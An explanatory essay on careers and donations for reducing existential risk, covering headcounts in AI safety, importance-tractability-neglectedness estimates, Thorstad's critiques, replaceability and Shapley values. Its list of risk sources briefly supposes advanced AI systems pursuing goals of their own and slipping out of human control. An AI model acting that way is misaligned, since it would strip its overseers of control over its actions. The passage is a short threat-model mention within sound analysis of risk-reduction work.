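# Careers and Donations for Reducing Existential Risk

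## What individuals can do about existential risk, and who already works on it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for the risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if civilisation never recovered. Individuals can try to reduce these risks through their work, donations, or both. Since about 2009, a small network of charities, researchers and funders has tried to work out where time and money do the most good. Much of this network grew out of effective altruism, a movement that compares ways of doing good by their evidence and cost.

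*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares two imaginary nuclear wars. One kills 99% of people and civilisation recovers; the other kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if only people now alive count, but vastly worse if future people count too, since a million more generations could live on Earth if it stays habitable for 100 million years, at one generation per century. Both wars are bad enough to be worth preventing for the sake of people now alive, which is why people who reject the argument about future generations often end up working on the same problems.

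### The main sources of risk

Most of the work concerns advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

- **Advanced AI.** Systems more capable than people could pursue goals of their own and slip out of human control, or a small group could use them to take power and keep it.
- **Engineered pandemics.** Someone could design and release a pathogen that infects most of the world before anyone shows symptoms and then kills a large share of those infected.
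- **Nuclear war.** Besides the direct deaths, smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years and cause famine far from the fighting.

These three risks also make one another worse. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd describes how AI models could help a non-specialist build a bioweapon, and how a state might threaten a pre-emptive attack because it fears a rival's lead in AI. He ranks climate change lower as an existential risk because, in his reading, the UN climate panel's worst-case scenarios would be hugely destructive but would leave most of the Earth habitable.

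Experts disagree about how likely existential catastrophes are, most of all for AI. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a February 2026 article from 80,000 Hours, gathers the main estimates. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put at least a 5% probability on extinction or a comparable disaster from advanced AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about how dangerous it would be. The tournament predates most of today's systems, and 80,000 Hours guesses that both groups would give higher figures now.

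The public debate has since grown louder but remains unsettled. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) contrasts two views. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, while the investor Marc Andreessen considers fears of extinction overblown. Anyone who picks a career or a charity in this area is therefore relying on a contested premise. 80,000 Hours accepts this and argues that the stakes justify preparing for a rapid transformation by AI even if its probability is only 10%.

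### Who a newcomer could join or fund

Many of the people closest to the risk work at companies. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose models and hire researchers, security engineers and policy staff to make their own products safer. In biosecurity, the useful firms may look ordinary. Todd thinks the field most needs people who can build organisations and engineer things like cheaper protective equipment, lights that sterilise indoor air, and systems that sequence waste water to catch a new virus early.

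Governments have powers that other organizations lack, such as negotiating arms treaties, stockpiling vaccines and regulating laboratories. Several have also set up AI bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities house research groups and train most of the specialists that other organizations hire. They also accept donations, which companies and government departments generally do not seek from the public.

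Nonprofits are the most varied group, and the one where a small donor has the most choice. Some do research. METR, for example, measures what AI models can do on their own. Some lobby or campaign. Others do fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and placing people. MATS runs fellowships for researchers, and BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses. Philanthropic funders support many of these nonprofits and employ grantmakers to find and assess projects. In a 2026 career review of fieldbuilding, 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the largest funder of AI safety work. A donor can give to a nonprofit directly or give to a fund and let its grantmakers choose.

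People without technical backgrounds can also do useful work. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd described the concentration of power through AI as a problem for social scientists and students of geopolitics at least as much as for engineers.

### What one more person or dollar adds

Marginal impact is the difference made by one more worker or one more dollar, and it can be far from the average. A charity whose first ten employees achieved a great deal may have little left for an eleventh to do, or its other work may be held up until it hires one. An organisation's average achievement is therefore only a rough guide to what another worker or donation would add.

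A shortage of staff is easily confused with a shortage of money. According to Qureshi's interview, METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. The interview's summary gives this as a reason to donate, but taken alone it shows only that METR is short of staff. Another skilled researcher would clearly help, while donations would help only if METR could use them to add researchers or to provide tools that let the current ones do more.

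### From giving to working

The modern habit of asking such questions about one's own life began with concern about global poverty. In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can with his colleague William MacAskill. Its members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to charities they believe are highly effective. In 2011 Todd and MacAskill started 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate number of working hours in a career. Todd traces its founding to data Ord showed him on how much ill health different medical treatments prevent per dollar.

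The early case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary, rested on how much good money can do in poor countries. 80,000 Hours estimates that money goes about 20 times as far among the world's poorest people as among the poor of rich countries, because the world's poorest are about 20 times poorer. It estimates that choosing the best health programmes adds a further factor of perhaps five, for a hundredfold gain overall. As a check, it notes that rich countries' health agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell has found programmes that save a child's life for about $3,000. These figures suggested that a person with good earning prospects might do best by earning to give, and for some years the press treated this as 80,000 Hours' signature advice.

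By the mid-2010s, 80,000 Hours was advising most of its readers against earning to give as a long-term plan and steering them towards direct work, meaning jobs whose own output is meant to solve the problem. One reason was that very large donors had arrived, so skilled people looked scarcer than money. Another was that the charity's priorities were changing. It first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, and in 2016 it concluded that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of its readers' lifetimes. Donors could fund tested programmes for preventing malaria, but in 2016 there was no tested programme for keeping control of a machine more capable than its makers, so people were needed to develop one.

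In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost all cognitive tasks) go well. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, praised the charity for acting openly on its convictions and called its view of AI defensible, though he does not share it. He was still disappointed, because the move felt to him like a step away from treating effective altruism as an open question.

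80,000 Hours has written more public advice on these careers than perhaps anyone else, but it also recruits for the field and has built its strategy around one cause. It is candid about this, and describes its ranking of problems as "unabashedly opinionated". Its factual claims are often accurate, but readers need a second source for its judgements about where people are most needed, and frequently none exists.

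### How many people already do this work

For AI safety the counts disagree by a factor of three or more, mostly because they count different things.

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated that 400 full-time equivalents were doing this work in January 2023, up from his earlier estimate of 300. His 90% interval was 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance research and advocacy.

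The best-known recent estimate of the number of AI safety workers is 1,100, from September 2025. It adds up estimates of the relevant staff at a little over a hundred organisations, with roughly 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones. It misses people whose employers do not call themselves AI safety organisations, including many academics, and has little coverage of Chinese institutions. It also overcounts, because some of the listed institutes work on AI ethics in general. 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 is probably too low and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. This estimate is the broadest and the hardest to check, because the charity gives no breakdown.

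The figure of 1,100 may be too low, or at least very narrow. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 people who have taken BlueDot Impact's courses now work full-time in AI safety. If the field had only 1,100 workers, former students of this one organisation, which has a staff of seven, would make up almost all of it. Either the field is a good deal larger or BlueDot's figure is based on a looser definition of an AI safety job, and probably both are true.

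Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for 2026, but a partial count exists for the companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column of 18 March, drew on work by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles after the companies declined to give figures. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about one in thirty of their more than 11,000 employees.

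Glass.ai used a broad definition. It looked at fellows on temporary contracts and people who hunt for bugs, and it counted work on protecting users' mental health, which has little to do with extinction. Three of the companies still called the numbers too low. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff reduce risks from advanced AI, but like the other two, it gave no number of its own. The 2025 count had credited Anthropic with 40 technical safety staff. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but much of it must come from the difference in definitions. The 373 cannot be added to the 1,100 because some people appear in both.

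Growth rates are also uncertain. 80,000 Hours describes a rise from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, or about 3,000%. The field has undoubtedly grown, but people who recount it keep finding early workers whom previous counts missed, and a small error in a baseline of a few dozen greatly changes the percentage.

Biosecurity and nuclear risk have no headcount of comparable quality, and deciding whom to count would be harder. A virologist, a hospital planner and a customs officer may each lower the chance of a catastrophic pandemic without thinking of it as their field. Defence ministries, weapons laboratories, diplomatic services and international inspectors all work on nuclear risk, so a count limited to nonprofits would leave out most of the work. For biosecurity, spending gives a rough indication of attention relative to other problems, though it can't be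 converted into a number of people. Todd estimates that the world spends under $10 billion a year on reducing the chance of the worst pandemics, compared with about $1.6 trillion of climate finance of all kinds.

80,000 Hours compares the few thousand people it counts as working on AI safety with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organization. It infers that each extra person in AI safety can make a bigger difference. The inference relies on diminishing returns, since the first people in a field take the best opportunities and a small field should have good ones left. This is a reasonable starting presumption, but headcount alone doesn't show why a field is small. It may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, or because it has too few experienced people to supervise beginners,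 and in either case another person may add little.

### Two questions behind every choice

Anyone choosing a job or a donation has to ask how much the work matters and how much of it would happen anyway. BlueDot is an example of how the answers combine. 80,000 Hours supposes that BlueDot's courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to enter the field, and so credits its small team with the equivalent of almost 100 careers. The 10% is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. At 2%, the courses would account for about 20 careers.

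The size of that number also doesn't determine how valuable the careers are. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some critics believe AI safety work has so far done more harm than good, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding its development. If they are right about a particular kind of work, a larger counterfactual contribution to it does more harm.

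## How to estimate the effect of one career or one donation

Nobody can identify the catastrophe that a particular career prevented, so estimates in this field rely on probabilities. The usual measure is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as one certain to save 100. However, it is hard to estimate these probabilities with much confidence.

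### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving devised a framework that splits the estimate into three parts. 80,000 Hours then developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is a product of three fractions:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
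- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the fractions cancels the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, or per extra year of work if the last fraction is measured in workers rather than dollars.

A problem can be large and neglected and still be a poor choice. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists think it would be very hard to slow. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because it concerns work that nobody has done yet. 80,000 Hours replaced a qualitative score for it in 2017 with the question of what share of the problem a doubling of resources would solve. The answer might be 10% to 100%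 for an easy problem and only 1% for a hard one.

### Why the next dollar usually does less

Returns often diminish so that each doubling of a field's resources buys roughly the same amount of progress. This happens when opportunities vary widely in cost and people take the cheapest first. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then achieves about as much as going from $2 billion to $4 billion. The total reduction in risk is k·ln(S) plus a constant, where S is the field's resources and k is larger for more tractable problems. One more dollar adds k/S, so it does a tenth as much in an equally tractable field with ten times the resources.

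Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites US drug approvals as evidence for this pattern. Approvals have accumulated at a roughly steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as a logarithmic curve predicts, though he grants that other causes may contribute. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the rule predicts at the start of a field's life and lower near the end. AI safety may be young enough for the formula to underestimate the effect of one more worker.

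Some projects also come in lumps. A vaccine trial that costs $100 million gains nothing from its first million unless someone supplies the rest.

In medicine, researchers can estimate k from historical data. Cotton-Barratt supposes that medical research funding grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase in resources then adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. Researchers have no similar data for existential risk because they can't observe reductions in the risk, so they have to estimate k by judgement.

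### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a field spends $1 billion and that doubling this would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. Then k is 0.001 divided by ln(2), or about 0.00144. Another $1 million cuts the risk by 0.00144 × (1 million ÷ 1 billion), or about 1.4 in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 12,000 expected lives saved, at roughly $85 each. The table shows results for other values of the two guesses.

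| Effect of doubling the field | Size of the field | Expected lives saved by $1 million | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $1 billion | 12,000 | $85 |
| 0.1 percentage points | $10 billion | 1,200 | $850 |
| 0.001 percentage points | $1 billion | 120 | $8,500 |
| 0.001 percentage points | $10 billion | 12 | $85,000 |

GiveWell estimates that saving a child's life costs about $3,000. The cost per life in the most optimistic row is 1/35 of that, while the cost in the third row is nearly three times as much as GiveWell's estimate. A hundredfold disagreement about tractability is therefore enough to reverse the choice between preventing extinction and preventing malaria, at least for a donor who counts only people now alive. Disagreements of that size are common in this field, and no experiment is likely to settle them.

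The $85 figure also assumes that one year of doubled spending is enough to lower the risk by 0.1 points. If it takes ten years, at an extra $1 billion a year, the doubling costs $10 billion and the $85 becomes $850.

The same calculation works for a career. 80,000 Hours' scoring table treats one full-time worker as roughly equal to $100,000 of annual spending. In the most optimistic row, a year's work by an average member of the field would save about 1,200 expected lives. This figure does not subtract the lives that would have been saved without that worker.

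### AI, pandemics and nuclear war compared

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, gather estimates for all three risks. Many come from Toby Ord, who in 2020 estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next hundred years. The last row below is Shulman and Thornley's rough estimate of what a ten-year US government programme would cost.

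| | Advanced AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk over a century (Ord) | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Another estimate | 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment (median of surveyed researchers) | 7.6% chance by 2100 of killing a tenth of humanity or more (Metaculus forecasters) | 5% chance of full-scale war within a century (Ord) |
| People or money already at work | A few thousand people | Under $10 billion a year | Mostly government staff, hard to count |
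| Cost of a ten-year programme | Up to $10 billion | About $300 billion | Up to $10 billion |

80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two points stand for a factor of ten. On Ord's figures, AI is about one point ahead of pandemics in importance. If AI safety has 3,000 workers and biosecurity spends $10 billion, AI gains another three points for neglectedness. Its lead is then four points, or a hundredfold, before considering tractability. The charity has reasonable confidence in differences of four or more and regards differences of three or less as close calls. AI's lead only just meets the four-point threshold, and would fall below it if AI safety already spent $1 billion a year.

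How nuclear war ranks against AI depends heavily on how importance is measured. By Ord's estimates, AI poses a hundred times as much existential risk, because humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war. The gap is much smaller when measured by expected deaths among people now alive. One estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite puts the expected deaths from famine after a US-Russian nuclear exchange at 5.5 billion. A 5% chance of such an exchange means about 275 million expected deaths. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone means 820 million, about three times as many. Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter, though he still puts the deaths in the billions.

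Tractability is the weakest part of the comparison. Pandemic prevention has the most concrete list of projects, which includes the protective equipment and waste-water monitoring that Todd favours, as well as prototype vaccines for the most threatening virus families. Shulman and Thornley also argue for it without forecasting unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

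Most proposals for reducing the risk of nuclear war are political, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, and experts disagree about their likely effects. Work on AI includes researching how to make systems do what people intend, studying how they work inside, and designing rules for developing them. This work may be cheap relative to the danger, but much of it is aimed at systems that do not exist yet.

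### How much weight the numbers can bear

80,000 Hours warns that its results are not robust. Taken literally, its scores imply that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, which the charity does not believe. A very high score may simply contain an unnoticed mistake. A problem's score also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Malaria scores better than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it, so an enthusiast can raise a cause's score by defining it narrowly.

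Multiplying guesses adds a further error when the guesses depend on one another. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) finds this error in a widely cited estimate for biosecurity. The estimate multiplies the expected number of biological catastrophes by the number of future lives at stake, although a world with more catastrophes has fewer future lives. Estimates for AI could go wrong in the same way. If AI is most dangerous when safety research is hardest, multiplying the average danger by the average tractability overstates what the research will achieve.

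80,000 Hours replies that even inaccurate measurement may be more useful than intuition alone, because problems often differ so much. This is a good reason to drop an option that looks poor on every plausible assumption, but a much weaker reason to prefer work on AI to work on pandemics, since the apparent difference between them is no larger than the likely error in the estimates.

Another worry is that tiny probabilities of enormous gains can dominate the estimate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Many people distrust any method that lets such a tiny probability outweigh a sure and substantial good, which philosophers call fanaticism. Thorstad adds that the cut is larger than it looks. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million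 chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to fall below about two in a million, while many people in the field put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

The worked example avoids the worst of this problem because it counts only people now alive, which caps the gain at 8.2 billion lives. $1 million still buys only a small chance, 1.4 in a million. But like paying for one metre of a flood wall, it contributes to a joint effort that, if the guess is right, would cut the risk by one in a thousand.

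People who care about the distant future have a different reply to the worry about tiny probabilities, which is that the probabilities are not tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a blog post answering Thorstad, puts the chance that some development will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement, so the reply avoids tiny probabilities by relying more on guesswork.

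### When the work makes things worse

Real projects can raise the risk, even though in the formula k/S more work always lowers it when k is positive. Safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, a worry that applies especially to jobs at AI companies. A biologist who publishes a way to make a virus more transmissible, to help vaccine designers, also informs anyone who wants to build the virus. A campaign that ties a safety law to one political party may turn the other party against it for years.

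Even work to protect Earth from asteroids could increase the risk. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) explains that full protection would need technology that can deflect a large asteroid, and that the same technology could send one towards Earth. Ord and others who worry about existential risk therefore think research on deflection would be a bad idea.

A chance of harm can greatly reduce the estimated benefit of a project. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering existential risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only 0.2 in a million, a third of the estimate that counts only the successes. If the odds were reversed, doing more of the work would increase the expected risk.

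When many people could each take a risky step, the person who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to take it. Shulman and Thornley describe this effect among competing AI developers. It applies equally to well-meaning researchers deciding whether to publish a hazardous result, since only one of them has to be too optimistic for the result to be released.

Doing nothing is not safe if the risk is high and others are making it worse. The practical response is to prefer work that has few ways to cause harm, and to consult critics before doing anything irreversible. Better masks and cleaner indoor air, for example, are hard to turn into weapons. Such clear cases are harder to find in AI, and people who disagree about whether a project helps or harms will not settle that by refining their estimates of k.

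### Does a higher risk make prevention less valuable?

Thorstad argues that reducing a danger can do less for the long-term future when the danger is greater, because a world in constant danger can expect a shorter future.

The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity's expected future is then worth v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

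Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected future beyond it. The two r's cancel, which leaves a gain of f × v. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Even removing this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value. If the cut is instead a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. The same cut is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

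Thorstad tests several ways to avoid this result. Assuming that each century is worth more than the last raises the value of reducing risk, but by much less if the risk is high. If the risk is 20% per century, reducing it by a tenth in this century and every future one is still worth only five ninths of a century's value.

High risk in later centuries makes surviving this one less valuable, unless the danger is a short "time of perils" after which humanity becomes much safer. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds about 16 expected centuries of human survival. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut adds only a tenth of a century. Similarly, a person who faces one dangerous weekend should spend heavily on surviving it, but someone who faces the same danger every day for a year will probably die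 whatever they spend.

The effect on practical estimates can be large. Thorstad reworks the biosecurity estimate mentioned above, in which $250 billion of spending cuts biological risk by 1%. One version of the original put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Once he includes a 20% risk per century from all sources, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending also lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. His benchmark for the best global health charities, based on GiveWell's 2021 figures, is about $100.

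*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that some dangers do not recur. A nuclear war could happen in any year for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may face the danger from the arrival of AI more capable than people only once. If humanity survives it, a benign AI might then help to control the other risks.

Uncertainty about the yearly extinction risk also affects the estimate. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, while at 0.01% it is about 37%. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should put the chance of survival near 18%, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

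The disagreement therefore depends on whether a much safer period is at all likely. Thorstad examines three arguments for expecting one, including appeals to growing wisdom and growing wealth, and finds none of them convincing. He sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger because it raises questions too large for his paper, but this is the most important case for anyone whose main concern is AI. Still, people who appeal to a safe future need an argument that it will arrive soon and last, and so far they have offered mostly hope and a few subjective probabilities.

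### The case from people alive today

None of this applies to the deaths that a catastrophe would cause now. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations do not matter. Combining Ord's estimates, they estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

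They then apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for safety rules to a programme against all three risks. They budget $400 billion for the programme and assume that it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. They define such a catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so the programme saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. The low end of the range that US transport officials use for the value of a statistical life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. Americans already alive gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is enough to exceed the cost.

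The 0.1-point figure is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the ways the decade might plausibly go. If the true figure were 0.05, the benefit to living Americans would be about $260 billion, and this version of the argument would fail. But the other assumptions are deliberately harsh. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points more realistic, and with that figure and more usual values for lives and discounting, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

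A programme can pass a government's test and still be a poor use of a donation. If a $400 billion programme cuts the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves an expected 5 million lives, at $80,000 each. That is an excellent price for a government that values a life at $7 million, but a donor could save a child elsewhere for $3,000. The worked example reached $85 per life mainly because it assumed the same reduction in risk would cost only $1 billion. To match that figure, a private donor or worker has to find the cheapest parts of such a programme or help persuade a government to pay for the rest.

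## Replaceability, personal fit and comparative advantage

The worked example valued a year's work without accounting for who else would have done it. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job about as well. To estimate it, a job-seeker has to trace the effects of a hiring decision well beyond the employer.

### What happens when someone takes a job

Suppose Ana and Ben are the two best candidates for a research post at a biosecurity nonprofit. Ana would produce 100 units of value a year there and Ben 80. If Ana takes the post, the employer gets her 100 units instead of Ben's 80, a gain of 20. Ben then goes to another nonprofit, where he produces 50 units a year. Without him that job would have gone to Chloe, who would have produced 40, so the second employer gains 10. Chloe may then take a third job that would have gone to someone else. The chain ends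 when someone fills a job that would have stayed empty, or leaves the field.

If Chloe leaves the field when Ana is hired, the two employers get 150 units with Ana (100 from her and 50 from Ben) and 120 without her (80 from Ben and 40 from Chloe), so Ana adds 30. This figure depends a good deal on what would have happened without her.

| What would happen without Ana | What Ana adds |
|---|---|
| Ben takes the research post and Chloe takes his other job | 30 |
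| Ben takes the research post and his other job stays empty | 70 |
| The research post stays empty | 100, less the value of the salary saved |

Ana must also subtract what she would add in her own next-best job. If that is 25, she would turn the post down if she compared herself only with Ben (a gain of 20), but take it if she counted the full chain (a gain of 30). She will rarely know which row of the table applies, but she can weight the rows by their probability. If there is a 30% chance that the post would stay empty and a 70% chance that the first row applies, the expected gain is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51 units, before allowing for the saved salary.

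In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls the comparison with one's immediate replacement the "Simple Analysis". He criticises it for ignoring the chain of further replacements, which he names the "Iteration Effect", and develops a "Sophisticated Analysis" that considers each step. The Sophisticated Analysis is correct in principle, but nobody can observe most of the steps.

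### MacAskill's argument

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013; in print 2014) uses replaceability to challenge the common view that charity work is the most ethical career. In its example, Sophie, a graduate, can either work as a doctor in the developing world for $50,000 a year or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate two thirds of it. As a charity doctor she would save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient who might save nine, which means that taking the job would save only one additional life a week. Her donations would be much harder to replace, because whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give little away.

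MacAskill has three further reasons for preferring the donations. They could pay for two charity workers, they could go to the best charities rather than to one that offered her a job, and she could redirect them as the evidence changed. He roughly estimates that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her. Donating would therefore do 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good.

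Replaceability contributes only a factor of two to that calculation. Most of the result comes from the tenfold difference between charities, which is hard to apply to existential risk, where nobody has measured how much more one organisation achieves than another. MacAskill also concedes in a footnote that real replacement can be considerably more complex than in Sophie's case, though he thinks the basic point still holds.

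### Where the simple version fails

Sophie's example assumes that the employer has a fixed number of places and will fill them all. Some employers instead have a fixed standard, and would rather hire nobody than someone who falls below it. Accepting an offer from one of these employers displaces no one, because the place would otherwise have stayed unfilled.

An organisation can change from one kind to the other. According to agent18's *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, accepted only 17 people for about 20 places in 2019 and would have taken more if it had found better candidates. A year later it had over ten times as many applications and expected to find more suitable people than it could give seed grants to. In AI safety, MATS links very selective hiring to a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors,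 which gives employers a reason to leave a post empty rather than make a weak hire.

80,000 Hours had sometimes presented the simple version itself. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd apologised for this and worried that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own. Besides citing unfilled posts and the chain of moves, he pointed out that the top candidate may be much better than the second. He added that the argument shows that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not by how much, so it may still be large.

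A shortage of good candidates also weakens the other half of MacAskill's argument, since his donor does good by paying for additional charity workers.

Some people use replaceability to excuse a harmful job. MacAskill argues that an engineer who joins a petrochemical company in order to donate makes nobody worse off if her replacement would have caused the same emissions. He does not extend this to "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing. Todd replies that half of a large harm is still a large harm, and that on most non-consequentialist moral theories it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it. The same dispute applies to anyone considering a job at a frontier AI company they think is doing harm.

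### Why everyone's impact can add up to too much

Counterfactual estimates can each be correct and still add up to the wrong total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes two donors with $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors fund P, all 15 units depend on each donor's gift, so their counterfactual impacts add up to 30. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10, but the total good done is 20. Two donors who each maximise their own counterfactual impact may therefore choose the worse plan.

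Adding up each person's counterfactual impact can also understate their combined impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so neither made a counterfactual difference, yet the invention was valuable.

Credit for a career is easy to count more than once. If a course, a fellowship, an employer and a donor were all necessary for one researcher's career, each can claim credit for all of it. Few training programmes have a comparison group that could show whether they were necessary.

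The Shapley value, a concept from the mathematics of cooperation, divides the credit so that the shares always add up to the total. Each participant's share is the value they add by joining the project, averaged over every possible order of joining. In project P, the first donor to join adds nothing and the second adds 15, so each donor's average is 7.5. For Q and R it is 10 each, so two donors who each maximise their Shapley value will choose the better plan.

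When applicants are plentiful, the method gives most of the credit for a hire to whoever created the job. Suppose a job is worth 100 units and n equally good applicants would otherwise be idle. The employer's arrival adds 100 in every order except those in which the employer comes first, so its share is 100 × n/(n + 1). An applicant adds 100 only by arriving second, straight after the employer, so each applicant's share is 100/(n(n + 1)). With one applicant, each side gets 50. With three, the employer gets 75 and each applicant about 8.3, and with seven, they get 87.5 and about 1.8. (Sempere prints 85.71 and 2.38 for seven applicants, which are the values for six.)

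These shares depend on how one counts the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to accept vaccination. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that were all needed.

Shapley values can also mislead someone whose partners have already acted. If the first donor has paid $1,000 towards P and cannot get it back, the second can add 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. Comparing a 7.5 share of P with the full 10 for Q would lead the second donor to fund Q, which adds less. Treating the first payment as settled corrects this, because it leaves only one decision-maker, whose Shapley value equals their counterfactual impact. Someone deciding on a job offer while everyone else's plans are fixed should therefore use the counterfactual estimate.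 Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterwards and for planning with people who have yet to decide.

### Comparative advantage with two people

People who can talk to each other may not need either formula, because they can compare the totals directly. Suppose an organisation needs one researcher and one operations manager, and has two candidates who would produce the following:

| | Research | Operations |
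|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 2 |

A is better than B at both jobs, and is better at research than at operations. But if A does research and B does operations, they produce 12 units between them. If they swap jobs, they produce 17. A gives up one unit by moving from research to operations, while B would give up six, so A has a comparative advantage in operations.

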